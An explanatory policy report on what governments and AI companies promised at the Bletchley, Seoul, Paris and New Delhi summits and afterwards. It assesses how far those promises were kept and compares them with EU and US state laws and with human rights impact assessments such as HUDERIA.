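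The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as its British and American members have from theirs, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the technical work of figuring out how to measure what a model can do. This may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since a government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still want good measurements.

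Britain and the United States were already working together before the Seoul summit, so some cooperation would have existed without it. Their earlier work does not explain as easily why the network also includes countries such as Canada and Singapore. The network's results are still incomplete. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call were still only "committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which implies that the network had not yet produced one that governments accepted.

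### The thresholds that ministers left behind

The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds before the summit in France. But the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no explanation of what happened to the idea. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), endorsers only "note the voluntary commitments launched" at the two earlier summits. Several companies had published their own thresholds by then, but the ministers had acknowledged a role for governments too.

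Part of the reason must be that governments would have found it hard to agree on which abilities were dangerous and which safeguards were adequate. The change of host also mattered, because no permanent staff carried unfinished work from Seoul to Paris. Nobody had to report on the task, so no government had to admit that the deadline had passed.

In May 2024, ministers described the task of setting risk thresholds, but neither the AI Act's computing threshold nor the Call for Control has completed it. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a review for the World Internet Conference, still recommended setting these thresholds before companies deploy the most dangerous systems.

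### What came of the Paris summit?

The Paris endorsers wrote less about danger but launched more. Their statement announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, open models, audits, computing power and training for projects that serve the public. This became Current AI, a partnership that started with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies. The statement doesn't name Current AI or mention its funding, although both were in place from the first day.

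Ten nations, including France, Germany, India, Nigeria and Switzerland, went further and endorsed a separate charter (MLex, *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations*, 2025). They committed to identifying their contributions and agreeing on shared objectives by 30 June 2025. It is unclear whether all ten did so. Deadlines are rare in summit texts, and this one was presumably easier to agree on among ten willing governments than among nearly 60.

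The endorsers also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, which opened it in April 2025. The agency already collected electricity data and had staff who understood it. By contrast, the statement gave no host, list of members or date for its "network of Observatories" on AI and jobs, and the network's current status is uncertain.

The most visible results came from two existing commitments that the endorsers reaffirmed, to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the UN. The Dialogue, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the news agency ANI. The Panel has published its *Preliminary Report*.

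Governments had already promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly then set up the Dialogue by resolution. The Paris endorsers' support may have helped a little, but the UN would almost certainly have gone ahead without it. No treaty requires the Dialogue either, so it is not evidence that only legal obligations get carried out. But it had the UN behind it, an organisation with staff, a fixed membership and a calendar.

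Some of what was launched in Paris had little to do with governments. *Open Trusted Data Initiative Launched at the AI Action Summit, Paris*, from the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research groups, describes a catalogue of training data with clear licences and known origins. The Alliance still lists the project, but it used the summit as a launch date, so the catalogue should not count as a promise that governments kept.

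### The New Delhi platforms

In their declaration, the New Delhi endorsers took note of some platforms and recognised others, but promised almost nothing about them. They can hardly have broken a commitment, though it is still fair to ask whether the platforms exist.

#### The Global AI Impact Commons

India launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of examples of AI in use around the world, at the summit, according to *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a press release from the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD). Anyone can read the collection online.

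Each entry lists the project's results, its partners and the money, staff and technology it needed. One covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. Singh and colleagues explain that it needs few resources and suits courts with a common law tradition, and that pilots have begun in Africa. A court administrator elsewhere can learn something about the system's practical demands before buying it.

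Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, who studied the Commons in a Carnegie essay, doubted that it would stay useful without a permanent institution, stable funding and people to check new entries. They also wanted it to include failures. At present it collects "impact stories", and a health ministry that reads only about successes will overestimate its own chances.

#### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

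Carnegie India counts 25 countries and international organisations that have endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to computing power, data and models. The declaration's 92 endorsers only took note of the Charter and did not assign anyone to run it. Judging whether the Charter has worked would require finding out whether researchers in countries such as Guyana or Mozambique can now get computing time that they couldn't get before.

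#### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is the hardest of the listed platforms to trace, and the only one that deals mainly with risks. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying systems in the Global South. The declaration's Trusted AI Commons appears to be the same idea under a new name.

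Five weeks after the summit, two Indian officials presented its main results in a live broadcast. NeGD's press release about the broadcast covers the Impact Commons, the Charter and a contest for resource-efficient AI that India runs with partners including France and UNESCO. It does not mention the Trusted AI Commons. This omission proves little, and the project may be under way, but its status is unclear.

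#### The rest of the list

The endorsers also noted several documents: playbooks on training workers and on AI infrastructure, and principles on retraining and on efficient AI. India could complete these by publishing them, even if no government followed the advice. A network of scientific institutions reached the announcement stage, according to NeGD. The declaration describes a platform on social empowerment as still in development.

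Singh and colleagues note that India announced a goal of 100,000 graphics processing units for its national computing programme by the end of 2026. The Indian government controls the budget for this goal. The international text contains no similar target.

It is also early to judge the results of the New Delhi declaration, which is only ten months old. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared 14 months after Bletchley. But the report had a chair and a secretariat long before it was published, while the declaration assigns no body to any of its platforms.

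### The record so far

The table includes platforms that governments merely noted, since critics and supporters both count them as results.

| Promise or platform | Responsible body | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific understanding of risk (Bletchley) | Independent writers; secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | Two full editions and two updates | Carried out; no guaranteed future |
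| State testing of new models (Bletchley, outside the Declaration) | National institutes and the EU's AI Office | Published tests; US assessments in 2026 | Carried out in some countries, with more focus on national security |
| Cooperation between institutes (Seoul) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Network formed in 2024 | Partly carried out; governments still seek a common framework |
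| Proposals on severe-risk thresholds (Seoul) | None | No thresholds in the Paris statement | Not carried out jointly |
| Public-interest AI platform (Paris) | Current AI | $400 million at launch | Set up |
| Observatory on AI and energy (Paris) | International Energy Agency | Opened in April 2025 | Carried out |
| Network of observatories on jobs (Paris) | None named | No host or date in the statement | Unclear |
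| Global Dialogue and scientific panel (reaffirmed in Paris) | United Nations | Geneva meeting and preliminary report | Carried out under earlier UN decisions |
| Global AI Impact Commons (New Delhi) | No permanent body when Carnegie India reviewed it | Public website | Launched; long-term funding uncertain |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (New Delhi) | None named in the declaration | 25 endorsers | Published; effect unknown |
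| Trusted AI Commons (New Delhi) | None named in the declaration | Not in NeGD's account of the main outcomes | Unclear |

### Who keeps track of the promises?

No government or international body keeps an official table of this kind. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, call this an "accountability deficit". They found that the New Delhi declaration has no mechanism for tracking its voluntary commitments, and that the summit series has no central secretariat and no way to follow results from one summit to the next. They warn that commitments may become "performative".

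The four writers work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and human rights groups together, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations want more influence for civil society, so they have a stake in the argument, but what happened to the Seoul thresholds supports it. Their description of an "institutional vacuum" is too strong if it includes the Safety Report and the network of institutes, which have continued under four different hosts. However, neither is responsible for checking whether governments keep their commitments.

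The Paris endorsers said they would "follow up on our commitments" at four events: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. These had different organisers and audiences, and none was the next summit in the series. The endorsers didn't specify which event would cover the jobs observatories. The New Delhi endorsers named no occasion for follow-up and referred only to "continued cooperation".

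The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, is building a Progress Hub to track actions from international summits. It plans to open the site to the public in spring 2027, more than three years after the Bletchley Declaration. The Partnership can ask ministries what they have done about their promises, but it cannot require them to answer.

Qiao and colleagues used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how prepared governments were in 24 countries. Their 22 indicators covered areas such as law, institutions, testing and incident reporting. Most of the countries had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, where something went wrong without causing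 harm.

The paper's method would miss confidential arrangements, which are likely in security matters, and was not designed to measure the summits' effect. Even so, the pattern it found also appears in the summit record. A government can found an institute, choose its tasks and take the credit, whereas a duty to report incidents may embarrass the government or a company it wants to attract. No declaration from the four summits created such a duty.

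### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Hickok and colleagues point out that its role was settled only during the New Delhi meeting, because the series has no agreed procedure for choosing hosts. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host in 2027 and hold the 2028 summit itself, but in March 2026 Hickok and colleagues described this as unconfirmed.

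When the choice is made late, a campaign group in Nairobi has to raise money for flights and staff before it knows who sets the agenda or how to contribute to it, whereas a large technology company can send staff from its Geneva office. The four writers fear that fewer people from poorer countries will take part than did in New Delhi, and that their concerns will get less attention.

Singh and colleagues think Switzerland is well placed to lead because it is neutral and hosts many international organisations. They suggest it could spell out what "trustworthy" AI requires in practice and start discussions on a shared scientific institution, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would test models for countries unable to afford it. They also think the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog. The New Delhi declaration does not list unfinished work, so the Swiss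 will have to decide which earlier promises to ask about.

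## Have companies kept the promises they made at the summits?

Companies have kept some of their promises, mostly the ones that outsiders can easily check. The largest American developers published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but eight of the 20 companies that signed had not published one ten months after the deadline. It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. Since 2025 the EU and several American states have turned parts of the Seoul promises into law.

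### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Britain added more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

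Each company was to publish a safety framework by the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, explaining how it would deal with severe risks from its frontier models. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. Companies had to set thresholds at which a risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless they reduced it enough. They also had to measure how close each model came to a threshold and explain what they would do if it reached one.

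The companies have promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it crosses a threshold and they can't find safeguards that bring the risk back down.

This was a stronger promise than anything governments said in Seoul, where ministers only acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds.

But the companies kept most of the decisions for themselves. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed one. It can withhold information from the public if publishing would increase the risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. It should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate".

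The companies also said that their approaches to all eight numbered commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as they explained the changes publicly. This includes the fourth commitment, which contains the promise not to deploy. A company could therefore weaken its most important promise and argue that it was still doing what it had agreed to in Seoul.

Companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments. In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked what the government was doing to make the companies honour them. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that Britain expected all of them "to stand by their agreements", and that its AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Several companies had missed the deadline, but Clark did not mention any of them.

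### Who published a framework?

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

That leaves eight signatories without a published framework: 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All three Chinese signatories are among them. Some of the eight may have had internal policies, but they had promised to publish a framework. Others could say that they no longer built frontier models, since the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That would be a reasonable defence for a company that had stopped competing at the frontier,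 but not for one that advertises its models as rivals to the best.

Even some of the 12 were late. xAI met the February deadline with a draft that covered only future models, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It did not publish the finished framework until August.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. To find out whether the company follows it, an outsider would need to know the unpublished test results, when the company ran the tests, and who decided to release the model and why. Most researchers who have studied compliance have had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so a company's score may depend more on how much it discloses and how well it writes than on how careful its work is.

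### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered whether each company identified and analysed its risks, had a plan for reducing them and made someone responsible for the plan. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI estimated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in the other frameworks.

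Companies scored lowest on the parts that matter most for the Seoul promise. They generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or say which capabilities would make them pause development. If a company's framework has no clear stopping point, it is very hard to show that the company should have stopped.

These scores depend on the standard used. A company could fairly reply that precise numbers would be guesses, because aviation regulators have decades of accident records and nobody has such records for AI systems that help to make weapons. But the companies had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

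The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, covers a wider range of conduct. Independent reviewers graded eight companies for the December 2025 edition on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, present-day harms, governance and planning for AI that might escape control. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. The index does not measure compliance with the Seoul text, which DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Still, its ranking is similar to METR's findings, in that the companies with the most developed frameworks also did best on other measures.

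Companies had a similarly uneven record on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

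### Late reports and broken promises

Complaints that companies were breaking their promises began before the Seoul summit. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the new agreements "speak for themselves". Access did improve, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had published joint results from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

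In 2025 the disputes were mainly about documentation. Companies had promised in Seoul to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, which they usually did in a document called a model card or system card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

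OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. The company explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

In their replies, neither Google nor OpenAI denied that the document was late or missing, and both relied on a definition that the Seoul text leaves to companies. Google's defence is weaker, because an experimental model that millions of people can use carries much the same risks as a finished one. OpenAI had a better case, since it already had more capable models on sale. But if a company can decide which of its models count, outsiders can rarely prove a breach.

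The most serious dispute is over the promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, and CeSIA, a French think tank that works on major AI risks, accused the company of breaking its flagship commitment. According to CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, Anthropic had until then promised never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were sufficient. CeSIA thought most people had missed the change because they were watching Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense.

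Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals instead.

CeSIA was right that Anthropic had given up a central promise. It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke the Seoul commitments, because it published its reasons, as the clause on evolving approaches requires. Its argument about competitors may well be correct, but it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies agreed to stop "in the extreme" without making this depend on what their rivals did.

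### Which promises became law?

The Seoul commitments influenced companies' conduct most where legislators later used them as a model. Europe and three American states require large developers to have a safety framework, or will from January 2027.

In July 2025 a group of independent experts completed a code of practice for the general-purpose models covered by the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Those that sign can show they comply by following the code, and those that don't have to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

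The chapter on safety and security is similar to the Seoul text but stricter. Developers of the most powerful models must write a framework, define measurable levels of risk, and go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Independent evaluators must normally assess the model too, with exceptions, for instance if it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer makes the first judgement, but a regulator can now disagree. The code also covers companies outside METR's 12, such as Mistral AI, if they have a model in this category.

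California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

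SB 53 made the promise to have a framework a legal duty, but not the promise to stop. A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a change like Anthropic's would still be lawful. A company would break the law if it left the promise to stop on its website but ignored it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether the company did what its framework requires, which outside researchers mostly have to guess. But a company with a vague framework might pass easily.

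The table compares the Seoul promises with the code and the state laws.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Write one and give it to the AI Office | Publish one: California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Risk thresholds | Set by the company, with outside advice "as appropriate" | Measurable levels of risk, set by the company and open to challenge by the AI Office | California: the company must explain how it sets and assesses them |
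| Withholding a dangerous model | Promised if no safeguard is sufficient | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | California: no separate ban, but the company must follow its own framework |
| Outside checks | Consider outside results "as appropriate" | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Illinois: annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Human rights | Not mentioned | Fundamental rights count among the risks to consider | California: no duty on privacy or discrimination |

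The laws that made company promises binding mostly did not include human rights duties, partly because the companies had promised none in Seoul. The closest they came was a commitment to prioritise research on "societal risks". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants of one ethnic group would not meet that definition.

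Europe is a partial exception. Developers who sign the code must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, and must report serious incidents in which a model leads to a breach of EU rules that protect those rights. But the code requires a full assessment in every case for only four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies have much more freedom to decide that a risk to privacy or equality is not systemic.

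### What developers promised in the Paris Call

In November 2026, developers made new promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments also promised in it to work on a common framework for evaluating models. The version the Dutch government published has a separate passage on developers of frontier models.

The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, which is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised. Their shutdown promise is newer, and commits them to installing "fail-safe mechanisms" for models within their control, including during training and internal use. Such a mechanism might let staff stop a training run, cut off an agent's access to other computers, or withdraw a model from every customer at once. The promise covers internal use, when a company may run a new model on its own research for weeks before selling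 it and an agent could do damage.

Their support for independent evaluation has more conditions. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't already let outsiders test its models before release could claim that outside testing is inconsistent with its existing practices. Governments and companies together endorse a firmer paragraph, which commits them to comply with official safety standards, "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

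On internal governance, the developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management, monitoring for unexpected abilities, rigorous attempts to make their own models misbehave, and safe ways for researchers to raise concerns. They are "committed to working on" a clear structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, so a company could keep this commitment for years without finishing the structure.

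The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments in two ways. It does not repeat the promise to set risk thresholds or to withhold a model that crosses one. It also gives developers no deadline, whereas the Seoul signatories had about nine months to publish their frameworks.

### Who signed, and who stayed away?

The list of companies changed several times in November. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

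Only five of the nine companies that signed the Paris Call had signed the Seoul commitments. Stanciuc reported that Google and Meta did not sign the Call, and Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are not on the Dutch list either. The list also includes no Chinese developers, although three had signed the Seoul commitments. Several signatories, such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars, are not known for the kind of model that worried governments most. Much of the list's practical value therefore comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known makers of frontier models on it.

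Despite its absence, Google signed another set of voluntary promises, the Dumfries House Principles, in early December 2026, alongside Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland two months earlier. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep people in control. The ten principles also cover fairness and human dignity, which the Paris Call leaves out. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

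### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. The think tank was equally critical of the New Delhi summit in February. It titled its newsletter on that meeting *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), a joke about the declaration's seven themes.

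Macron described the result more generously. In a post that Stanciuc quotes, he said everyone present had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and making developers take responsibility.

The text of the Call supports CeSIA's criticism. It sets no penalty for a signatory that never installs a shutdown mechanism, and it gives nobody the job of checking. Without shared limits, two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models, release them with very different safeguards, and both say they had kept their word. Macron can fairly answer that the Call includes official oversight, but this only helps where national authorities have standards to enforce, as they do in the EU.

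A parallel agreement in the United States may be a better test of whether voluntary promises can work. In September 2026 the Trump administration and major developers agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reports that the White House's AI task force has set deadlines for four of the commitment's promises. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

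## Do the declarations provide for impact assessments?

No summit declaration requires a human rights impact assessment, either before or after a system goes into use. Governments have mostly asked for model evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An impact assessment studies how a model's use affects particular people, so each method can find harms that the other would miss.

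### How an impact assessment works

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives public bodies and companies a method for studying how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later.

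Suppose a city police force wants live facial recognition cameras in a shopping district. The software would compare every passing face with a watchlist and alert an officer when it found a match.

The force would start by describing the system and its setting. Assessors would look for risk factors in where the police will use the system, how its developers built it, and how officers will operate it. Examples would be a history of discriminatory stops in the district, training images with few dark-skinned faces, and officers who trust an alert over what they see themselves.

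At this stage the assessors also consider what HUDERIA calls "zero questions" about whether the force should use the system at all, such as whether existing methods would do the job better, whether the data is good enough, and whether somebody could misuse the cameras. The assessment can end here if the system is incompatible with human rights, because the force should then drop it. It can also end if the system poses almost no risk, since the Council did not want to require a long procedure for harmless software.

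Next, the force would identify and consult the people the cameras affect. That means everyone who walks past, including children, demonstrators and people going to a mosque or a clinic. HUDERIA pays particular attention to people who face the greatest risk or have the least influence over the system. Assessors should also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, since a team of senior officers and engineers may include no one whom the police have stopped by mistake.

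APC (2025), a network that campaigns for digital rights, argues that a state buying AI should critically examine the public goals and high cost of the purchase. If the police consult residents only after signing the contract, the city has a financial reason to ignore the residents' views.

The assessors then judge how severe and how likely each harm is. Severity consists of scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo it).

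A hypothetical example shows why the scope of an impact assessment needs care. Suppose 40,000 people pass the cameras each day, and a tenth of them belong to an ethnic minority. The software wrongly flags one in 10,000 faces from the majority and one in 2,000 from the minority. That makes 3.6 wrong alerts a day for the majority and two for the minority, or about 2,000 a year in total, with more than a third of them for the minority.

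Most of these alerts might lead only to an awkward conversation, but one could lead to a night in custody and a lost job. Under HUDERIA, assessors can treat either grave harm to a few people or milder harm to many as a high risk. They also consider wide and lasting effects on democracy. If people stop going to demonstrations because of the cameras, the city has a problem even though nobody has suffered an obvious injury.

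The force should first try to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the person's earlier situation, and only then to pay compensation. It could keep the cameras away from demonstrations, require officers to check a person's identity before acting on an alert, delete records of mistaken matches, and compensate anyone it wrongly detained. It should also make specific people responsible for each measure.

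Finally, the force would publish its findings and its plan, and repeat the assessment when the system or its use changes. The Council of Europe gives the example of an organisation that first uses face recognition to check identities and later to pick out petty criminals at a concert. Even if the software were the same, the first assessment would no longer be much use.

HUDERIA is optional and has no legal force. Its users may skip steps, including consultation, and the Council says the supporting materials do not set minimum standards. A police force could therefore carry out a minimal assessment, without consulting any residents, and still say it had used HUDERIA. As of the April 2026 edition, the Council was still planning detailed guidance on consultation and on who is responsible for what.

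### What would each method miss?

An evaluator could test the police software on thousands of photographs and find the higher error rate for the minority. The supplier could then fix the fault and make the software almost perfectly accurate. If the police used it to identify everyone at a protest against the mayor, that accuracy would make the harm worse, even though the software would easily pass its evaluation. Identifying this harm requires asking what the police plan to do with the cameras.

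Suppose a city library buys a chatbot to help people fill in benefit forms. An impact assessment might find that the chatbot gives bad advice in Somali, or that it stores details of people's illnesses. If the underlying model can also guide a user through making a nerve agent, an AI safety institute might discover this in an afternoon. The library's assessors are very unlikely to discover it, because they have no reason to look and no chemist to judge the answers.

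Impact assessments and model evaluations overlap, because the Council of Europe lists poor testing, misuse and malicious attacks among its risk factors. A good impact assessment would therefore use evaluation results. Evaluators could also study a model's effects on people, but they usually test it before anyone knows which police force or library will buy it.

### What governments asked for

At Bletchley, governments wanted developers to test and evaluate frontier models, and planned to develop evaluation metrics and testing tools themselves. They also referred to a wider global approach to "understanding the impact of AI in our societies", but did not ask anyone to assess the impact of individual systems.

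The Seoul ministers came closer. They said that an assessment of a frontier model might consider, among other things, the setting in which a company deploys it and how many people it reaches, both of which belong in an impact assessment. But the ministers were writing about severe risks from the most capable models, so their list would not cover simple software that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits.

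The Paris statement of 2025, in the text from the Prime Minister of Canada, deals with impacts on jobs and energy use, which its endorsers wanted observatories to study. An observatory might report that clerical jobs are disappearing across Europe, but it would not assess whether one warehouse's new scheduling software treats staff fairly.

The New Delhi declaration requires no assessment of any kind, which is unsurprising in a text that mentions neither risk nor rights.

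Only the Call for Control requires a step before deployment, which is testing of frontier models, with independent evaluation. The Paris Call of November 2026, which the Government of the Netherlands published under the title "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security", lists "risk-assessment" among the material that a public repository could hold. A government could add an assessment of its own welfare software, but the signatories did not agree to produce one.

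In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, according to Xinhua. News reports on the Bridgetown Call to Action do not mention impact assessments.

Model evaluation probably suits diplomats better than impact assessment. One institute can test a model and share the result with 20 governments, while an impact assessment of cameras in Marseille is of limited use in Nairobi. Evaluation also puts the developer under scrutiny, whereas an impact assessment of facial recognition or welfare software often does this to the government itself, and few governments volunteer for that at a summit.

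### What the treaty and the AI Act require

Article 16 of the Framework Convention, which is not yet in force, obliges states to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of the context, how severe and likely the risks are, and, where appropriate, the views of affected people. States must also consider whether some uses require a moratorium or a ban, but they can decide who carries out the assessments and which method to use.

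The EU AI Act is more specific. Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use one. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. They must also explain what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a national authority.

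| | Framework Convention, Article 16 | EU AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States, which decide who carries out assessments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
| When | Throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
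| What must be published | Nothing, although there must be documentation | A summary, for most public bodies; nothing for private firms |
| Start date | When the treaty enters into force | 2 December 2027 |

The list of users that must do the assessment leaves out ordinary private employers that screen applicants with AI, even though the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. The software's provider must manage risks to fundamental rights, but may know little about the employer's workforce or past discrimination.

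The publication rule is weak for police, migration and border authorities, where secrecy matters most. Other public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but these authorities register in a section the public cannot see and do not have to include the summary. Residents could therefore learn more about an assessment of school admissions software than about one of police cameras.

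A stricter rule already applies to live facial recognition. Police in the EU must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it in public places for one of the few permitted purposes. The later date applies if they run recorded footage through the software afterwards, because that use is high-risk but not banned. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that stand-alone biometric systems are in the group postponed to December 2027. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for older systems, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary on the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys.

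The amendment that postponed these rules also changed the assessment. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the change as "greater allowances". EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessment was kept despite pressure to weaken or remove it. But users can now refer to a data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data.

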